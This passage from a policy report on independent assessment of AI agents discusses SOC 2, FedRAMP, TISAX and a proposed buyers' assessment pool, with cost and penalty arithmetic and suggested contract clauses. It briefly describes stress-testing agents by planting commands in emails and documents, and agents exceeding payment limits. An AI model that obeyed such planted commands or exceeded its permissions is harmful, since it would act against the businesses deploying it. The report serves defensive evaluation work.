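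Even assessors who want to do good work also find it difficult. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it remains "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Experts disagree about which risks matter most. A licensing agency would have to approve assessment methods before anyone knew whether they predicted harm, and revise its rules as evidence came in.

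Britain has started by supporting AI assessors, without requiring companies to hire them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, though independent assessors made up a fairly small part of it. The roadmap identifies problems with quality, skills and access to information. It sets out plans for a voluntary code of ethics, a description of the skills assessors need and an £11 million fund for new methods.

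Developing an auditing profession is slower than licensing auditors, but a country that requires audits before it has enough competent auditors may get many bad audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. The European Union is working on the same problem for the most capable models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop on how to judge outside evaluators' qualifications and independence.

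### Vendors that rent their models

Most companies that sell agents don't train frontier models. A start-up with 30 employees might rent a model from Anthropic, connect it to hotels' booking systems and sell the resulting agent to 500 hotels. It would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds for audits. The Illinois audits and the White House accord wouldn't cover it either, because they concern frontier developers.

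The hotels would learn little from an audit of Anthropic. The FRONTIER Act addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If the start-up's agent issued wrong refunds worth $20,000 a year at each hotel, the total would be $10 million a year, or 1% of the Act's damage threshold, spread over thousands of small mistakes. An IVO could find Anthropic's protection against catastrophes excellent without examining the instructions and permissions that led to the refunds.

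Connecticut's act comes closest to covering the start-up. Its pilot has no size threshold, and verifiers must have procedures for reassessing a model when its "deployment context or intended use" changes. But the act concerns AI models, and it isn't clear whether a verifier could approve a whole agent built on someone else's model. The start-up would also have to volunteer, and it might see little benefit because the verification counts only in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. A court might not treat a hotel's lost refunds as either.

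## Assessments that buyers commission and share

The 500 hotels that use the start-up's agent need to know roughly the same things about it, so they could hire an assessor together instead of relying on what the start-up chooses to show them. American government agencies already share assessments when they buy cloud software, and carmakers share them when they check how suppliers protect confidential designs. The seller still hires the assessor in both markets, so neither is a complete model for agents, but each has features worth copying.

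### How companies buy agents now

Companies mostly put agents through the process they already use for other software. They send the vendor a security questionnaire, ask for a SOC 2 report, try the product for a few weeks and negotiate a contract. Drata (2026), which sells audit preparation software, reports that purchasing teams in the Americas often ask for a SOC 2 report early in a deal. About 70% of Drata's customers have one, though these companies already pay for help with compliance.

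These assessments are slow. For ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 1,465 people who assess vendors of all kinds. Sixty-three percent said one assessment takes their team more than 40 hours, and 64% of those at large organisations said it takes more than four months from start to finish. Forty percent had a backlog, and 51% never measured whether their assessments worked. ProcessUnity sells software for managing these assessments, so it has a reason to stress the delays.

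Buyers also duplicate much of each other's work. If each of the 500 hotels spent 40 hours assessing the same start-up, they would spend 20,000 hours in total, mostly reading the same documents, and might never test the agent.

Nobody seems to have measured how often buyers read the reports they collect. The security consultancy NCC Group says in *Is a SOC 2 report enough to assess a third party* that organisations "rarely take the time to fully read and understand the report", but gives no figure. HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* (2026) describes teams that collect reports in bulk and record "SOC 2, yes" in a column. DeepDelver said much the same about its own large customers. NCC Group sells security assessments and HITRUST sells a rival certificate, so neither is neutral, but all three accounts agree. Many vendors share reports through web portals that can log each download, so the companies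 that run those portals could probably settle the question.

A buyer who reads only the auditor's opinion can miss exceptions and gaps in the audit's scope. HITRUST's announcement describes research on 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms. All 103 had a clean opinion, but 40% also listed exceptions that the reader had to weigh. None of the audits tested the vendor's suppliers, which for many agent vendors would include the company that provides the model.

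Buyers rely on certificates but complain that they can't see enough detail. In a survey by the security company Sophos, only 5% of organisations fully trusted their security vendors, and the main obstacle was a lack of accessible, detailed information (*Only 5% of organizations have full trust in their cybersecurity vendors*, 2026). The strongest driver of trust in the same survey was verifiable evidence such as certificates and outside assessments, according to ITPro's *95% of organizations don’t fully trust their cybersecurity vendors*.

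Buyers usually see an agent work in their own setting only during the pilot. Most pilots test whether the agent is useful, with cooperative staff and ordinary requests. A buyer can learn more in the same few weeks by planting commands in some of the emails and documents the agent reads, to see whether it follows them.

Contracts often leave the buyer with most of the risk. Software vendors commonly cap their liability at around a year's fees, so a company that pays $60,000 a year and loses $400,000 to wrong refunds might recover at most $60,000. AI Standard of Care's *AI vendor due diligence*, an unsigned guide, recommends negotiating a right to audit, notice before material changes to the model, and a right to end the contract if the vendor fails an audit. It is unclear how many buyers get these terms.

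### FedRAMP and Microsoft's government cloud

The US government created FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, in 2011 so that agencies could stop vetting the same cloud services separately. Under the original process, a cloud provider hired an accredited assessor to test its service against federal security standards. An agency reviewed the result, then FedRAMP staff reviewed it, and other agencies could then reuse the work.

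FedRAMP thus reduced duplication and added a second reviewer whom the seller didn't pay. That reviewer proved useful with GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. ProPublica reports that Microsoft hired two assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos, and that both recommended the product. But a former FedRAMP reviewer said both firms had privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information from Microsoft to assess it properly. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such warnings in confidence because it knew they might not want to upset the client paying them.

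Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. If the reviewer is right, though, the conflict of interest affected the assessors' reports more than their opinions. A buyer who can talk to the assessor without the vendor present may learn something that isn't in the report.

FedRAMP's staff spent 480 hours reviewing Microsoft's GCC High and held 18 technical sessions with the company. They wanted diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers, and in October 2023 they gave up on the review. A new director restarted it in 2024. His team got through only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised the product anyway on 26 December 2024, with a warning about unknown risks.

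Former reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail, although Microsoft blames the lack of a standard for the diagrams. Vendors deserve to know in advance what would satisfy a reviewer. The main reason for approving GCC High was that several agencies already used it, since the rules had let them adopt it during the review. A company that gives an agent to 3,000 employees before anyone has assessed it will similarly find it hard to act on a bad result.

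FedRAMP has since changed the assessor's job. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that FedRAMP is now expected by law to do the assessing itself, though it may use outside assessors to check the evidence. According to *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors in this process must check every rule and no longer recommend for or against certification. An assessor can therefore no longer recommend a client for certification, which was the most valuable favour it could do. However, the separate assessment report is also gone, and the provider keeps the assessor's findings in its own records. FedRAMP expects assessors to explain their findings and concerns to FedRAMP staff, which should make it harder for a provider to play them down.

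The rules for assessors are fairly strict. FedRAMP (2026) requires them to be accredited by A2LA, an American accreditation body that inspects each assessor every year. An assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years and can't assess a service within two years of advising on it. One that loses its recognition twice can never get it back. *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* describes a proposal to make providers report what they pay their assessors. FedRAMP would keep the figures confidential, but they could help it spot unreliable assessments, because very low fees were an early sign of invented readings in Gujarat.

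FedRAMP also runs a simple check of its own. In July 2026 it emailed providers' security contacts to see whether anyone would answer, and followed up with those who didn't. It gave providers that still hadn't replied until 4 August to submit a plan to fix the problem or risk losing their certification. A group of agent buyers could do something similar by reporting a staged incident to each vendor and timing the response.

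It is too early to judge FedRAMP's new route, FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP opened it to all providers last summer and is making the new rules compulsory from January 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). Four classes, A to D, replace the old low, moderate and high levels (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification, equivalent to the old moderate level, only in November.

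FedRAMP, the second reader, may also have become weaker. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. This division of work is reasonable if agencies read the information, but many lack the staff to do so. An agency may therefore treat the certificate as a judgement that the service is secure, which FedRAMP never intended.

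### TISAX and the carmakers

Carmakers send suppliers drawings and prototypes of unreleased models, and many used to audit each supplier's security themselves. According to ENX Association's *TISAX*, those separate audits were inefficient and often inconsistent. The Trusted Information Security Assessment Exchange (TISAX) replaces them with one assessment that a supplier can share with all its customers. Magić (2026) reports in *Milestone for Information Security* that more than 20,000 locations held a valid TISAX label in December 2025.

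TISAX's best feature is its fixed scope. A company seeking ISO/IEC 27001 certification can decide which parts of its business to include, whereas a TISAX assessment covers everything at the listed locations that matters for protecting the customer's information (Gleich, 2025, *Get through the TISAX assessment process*). Well over 99% of participants use this standard scope. The supplier chooses which locations to list and can leave out one that would fail, so a carmaker still has to check that the list includes the factory it deals with.

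The ENX Association, an industry body, approves the auditors and monitors their work. It also brings them together every three months to keep their methods consistent (Magić 2026, *Driving Global Consistency in Cyber Security Assessments*). An auditor can't assess a company it has advised, but the supplier still chooses the auditor from the approved list and pays for the assessment.

TISAX also lets suppliers hide failures. Gleich reassures them that they can take as many assessments as they want and that "no one has to see the results of your first attempt." If each auditor had a 25% chance of mistakenly passing a supplier whose security was too weak, a supplier that fixed nothing and tried three different auditors would have a 58% chance of passing at least once. Most suppliers presumably fix what the auditor found before trying again, but their customers can't tell which ones did.

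Although carmakers designed TISAX, they often learn only that a supplier passed. A TISAX report has five levels of detail, from basic facts about the assessment to a description of every finding, and the supplier decides how much each customer sees. Gleich recommends sharing only the basic facts and the label, because that is enough for most customers.

Two smaller rules would suit agents well. A supplier can't withdraw a result once it has shared it. It also can't publicise its result outside the exchange, and ENX issues no certificate, so vendors' marketing departments can't turn a narrow assessment into a general claim of safety, as they did with Gartner's lists.

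Other parts of TISAX would work badly for AI agents. Its auditors examine how a supplier manages information security, which changes slowly, and its label lasts three years, which is far too long for an agent.

### A shared assessment for agents

Suppose 40 regional banks want to use the same customer-service agent. They set up a non-profit pool and agree on a standard set of tests, such as commands planted in emails and requests for refunds above the agent's limit or for another customer's records. Each bank pays into the pool, and the pool's staff pick an assessor at random from an approved list.

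The assessor first tests the vendor's standard product. It then runs a shorter set of tests on each bank's configuration (the agent with that bank's instructions, tools and permissions) in a copy of the bank's systems filled with invented customers. If 500 independent sessions produced no failures, the bank could be 95% confident that the failure rate in situations like those tested was below 0.6%.

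Every member receives the failure rate for each kind of test, along with the number of sessions, the exact version, the tools, the data and the dates. A second assessor repeats a random tenth of the work. If the vendor changes the model or adds a tool, the pool tests the agent again.

| Part of the arrangement | Status | Evidence or nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers agree on one standard and scope | Used elsewhere | TISAX |
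| Buyers pay into a pool | Used elsewhere | American car insurers fund crash tests together |
| The pool pays a fixed fee, whatever the result | Tested | Gujarat, where the researchers raised the money |
| An independent body assigns the assessor | Tested | Gujarat |
| The assessor tests each buyer's configuration | Only proposed as a shared service | AIUC says it is experimenting with tests of single deployments |
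| Members see failures and the exact scope | Used elsewhere | The insurers' crash-test institute publishes bad ratings |
| A second assessor repeats a sample | Tested | Gujarat |
| A new model or tool triggers a retest | Only proposed | A TISAX label can expire early if the supplier moves |

"Tested" here means tested on factories, and only as part of one package.

Sharing makes the work affordable. Suppose the common tests cost $120,000, testing each configuration costs another $8,000, and back-checks add a tenth to both. A bank paying for all of this alone would spend about $141,000. In a pool of 40 members, it would spend about $12,000, plus its share of the pool's running costs.

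A full assessment after every edit to the agent's instructions would be unaffordable, so the pool might save it for new models and new tools and run a short set of automated test sessions after smaller changes. Suppose the set has 300 sessions and the pool investigates if three or more fail. It would investigate about 94% of the time if the true failure rate had risen from 0.2% to 2%, and about 2% of the time if the rate were still 0.2%. Running the same set every month would also help catch changes that the vendor forgot to mention or didn't know about.

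The pool shouldn't require vendors to get its approval before every change. FedRAMP moved away from prior approval in 2025, when it drafted a standard that let cloud providers make significant changes without first asking the government, according to Sheppard Mullin's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards*. A vendor that finds a security hole should close it at once. The pool can test the new version the next day, and members can limit what the agent may do until the results arrive.

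### How large the penalty must be

Back-checks deter an assessor only if it expects to lose more from a false pass than it gains. The penalty has to satisfy

penalty > gain from a false pass / (share of reports checked × share of checked false passes caught).

If a false pass earns the assessor $150,000 in repeat business, the pool checks 10% of reports, and every check of a false pass exposes it, the penalty must exceed

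$150,000 / (0.10 × 1) = $1.5 million.

The required penalty rises quickly if the pool checks less often or the back-checks miss things.

| Reports back-checked | If every checked false pass is caught | If half are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $6 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $750,000 | $1.5 million |

A small assessor may not be able to pay a $1.5 million fine, and a fine it can't pay won't deter it. Expulsion from the pool is also a penalty, and would cost the assessor $750,000 if it earned $150,000 a year in profit from the pool and expected to stay for five years. The pool could hold the other $750,000 as a deposit, but few small firms could afford one that large.

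Reducing the gain would be much cheaper. If the pool assigns assessors at random, the vendor has no repeat business to offer. A dishonest assessor could still save money by skipping the tests and inventing the results. If that saved $20,000, a $200,000 penalty would be enough at the same 10% rate, and expulsion alone would cost the assessor more than that. This calculation leaves out bribes, which could raise the gain again. Still, random assignment probably does more for honesty than any fine the pool could realistically collect.

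Large penalties also create a risk for honest assessors. In the earlier example of a 200-session back-check, an accurate report had just under a 2% chance of looking false. The pool could penalize an assessor only if the report also looked false in a second back-check, which would cut that chance to less than one in 2,500. But more false passes would then go unpunished. If each round caught 94% of them, only 88% would be caught in both, and the $1.5 million penalty would have to rise to about $1.7 million.

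### Objections to pooling

Security certification can be slow and expensive for small vendors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products. According to the survey, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms did not seek certification because of the cost. With a buyers' pool, vendors would not pay the fee, but they would still have to answer questions and fix faults. The harder problem is that members would naturally choose to test agents they already use, which favours established vendors. The pool could reserve a few places each year for newcomers chosen by lot.

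**Confidentiality.** The department also reports that companies may refuse to share information with assessors for commercial reasons, or because they fear exposing their systems to attack. The pool's assessor would need less confidential information than someone auditing the vendor's code, because the assessor would mainly watch what the agent does. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by wildandempty, proposes a short public summary, a confidential technical annex, and a bundle of evidence that lets other assessors rerun the tests. The pool could similarly share the results with members but the attacks only with assessors. Banks also have confidential information, so the pool should remove a bank's name and instructions before other members see the results for its configuration.

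Professional secrecy could also hinder back-checks. Some TISAX auditors are accountants who normally can't discuss a client's affairs with anyone else, so every participant has to release them from secrecy so that they can talk to ENX. A pool would need a similar release from each vendor.

**Free riding.** A bank could let the other 39 pay and then get a copy of the report from one of them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present state of such assessments "unsustainable", so funding is a concern. TISAX limits free riding by giving results only to participants. A company without an assessment of its own can normally receive no more than five results and can't browse those that others have published. For agents, testing each bank's own configuration would also discourage free riding, because a leaked copy of another bank's results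 is a poor substitute. Some leakage would be tolerable as long as enough members still found the work worth $12,000.

Banks that pool their assessments compete with one another, so a joint decision not to buy from a vendor could be an illegal boycott under competition law. Members can also misuse a safety body's authority against a competitor. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers, including an executive of one manufacturer, used its authority to suggest that a competitor's boiler device was unsafe. A pool can reduce the risk by publishing its criteria, admitting any buyer, letting vendors appeal and keeping prices out of its discussions. Each bank should also decide for itself what to buy. The pool would need a competition lawyer from the start.

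British assurance firms told the department that they struggle to find people who combine technical, legal and governance skills. The department thinks it is too early to accredit the firms themselves, so a pool would have no official list of good firms to copy. But a pool that assessed 30 agents a year, with two people spending four weeks on each, would need only about five full-time assessors. Hundreds of companies testing the same agents separately would need far more. A pool could start with one kind of agent and three or four firms, then use their back-check scores to decide which firms to keep.

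### What one buyer can do alone

A company doesn't have to wait for a pool. IAPP's *10 questions to ask health tech AI vendors* recommends putting questions in writing in the request for proposals, while vendors are still competing for the business. For an agent, these six would be a good start:

1. Which version of the agent did each outside assessor test, with which model, tools and data, and on what dates?
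2. How many outside assessments has the agent had in the past two years, and can we see all the reports, including the bad ones?
3. How many sessions did each kind of test include, and how many failed?
4. Who chose the assessor, who paid, and who could edit the report?
5. Which actions can the agent complete without a person's approval if they reach outsiders, spend money or change records?
6. When did the agent last do something it shouldn't have, and how long did you take to notice?

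The first question follows Lenny Zeltser's advice in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He warns that an audit whose scope is described only as "the agent" probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use. A vendor that answers "never" to the last question either has very few customers or isn't checking.

The contract can then turn some of the answers into promises. The figures below are only starting points for negotiation.

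| Clause | What it might require |
|---|---|
| Testing | The buyer or its assessor may test the agent at any time through an ordinary account, plant commands in a test copy of the buyer's data, and share the results with other customers |
| Changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model or tool and keeps the old version available during that time; it may make urgent security fixes at once but must report them within a day |
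| Forbidden actions | The agent never submits a form to an outside website or pays more than $500 without a person's approval |
| Incidents | The vendor reports within 72 hours any serious incident involving the same version, even at another customer |
| Logs | The vendor keeps a record of every action for 12 months and lets the buyer read its own |
| Liability | The usual cap doesn't apply to losses from forbidden actions, which have a separate limit of $1 million backed by insurance |
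| Exit | The buyer may leave and recover prepaid fees if the agent fails an agreed test twice |

A small buyer won't get all of this from a large vendor. IAPP warns that established general-purpose AI companies may be unwilling to accept a customer's special requirements. The rights to test the agent and to hear about changes are worth asking for first, because the vendor can grant them easily and the buyer can't check much without them. Some software licences forbid customers to publish test results, so the buyer should check for this before signing. If the vendor won't promise that the agent will never make large payments, the buyer can deny the agent permission to make them.
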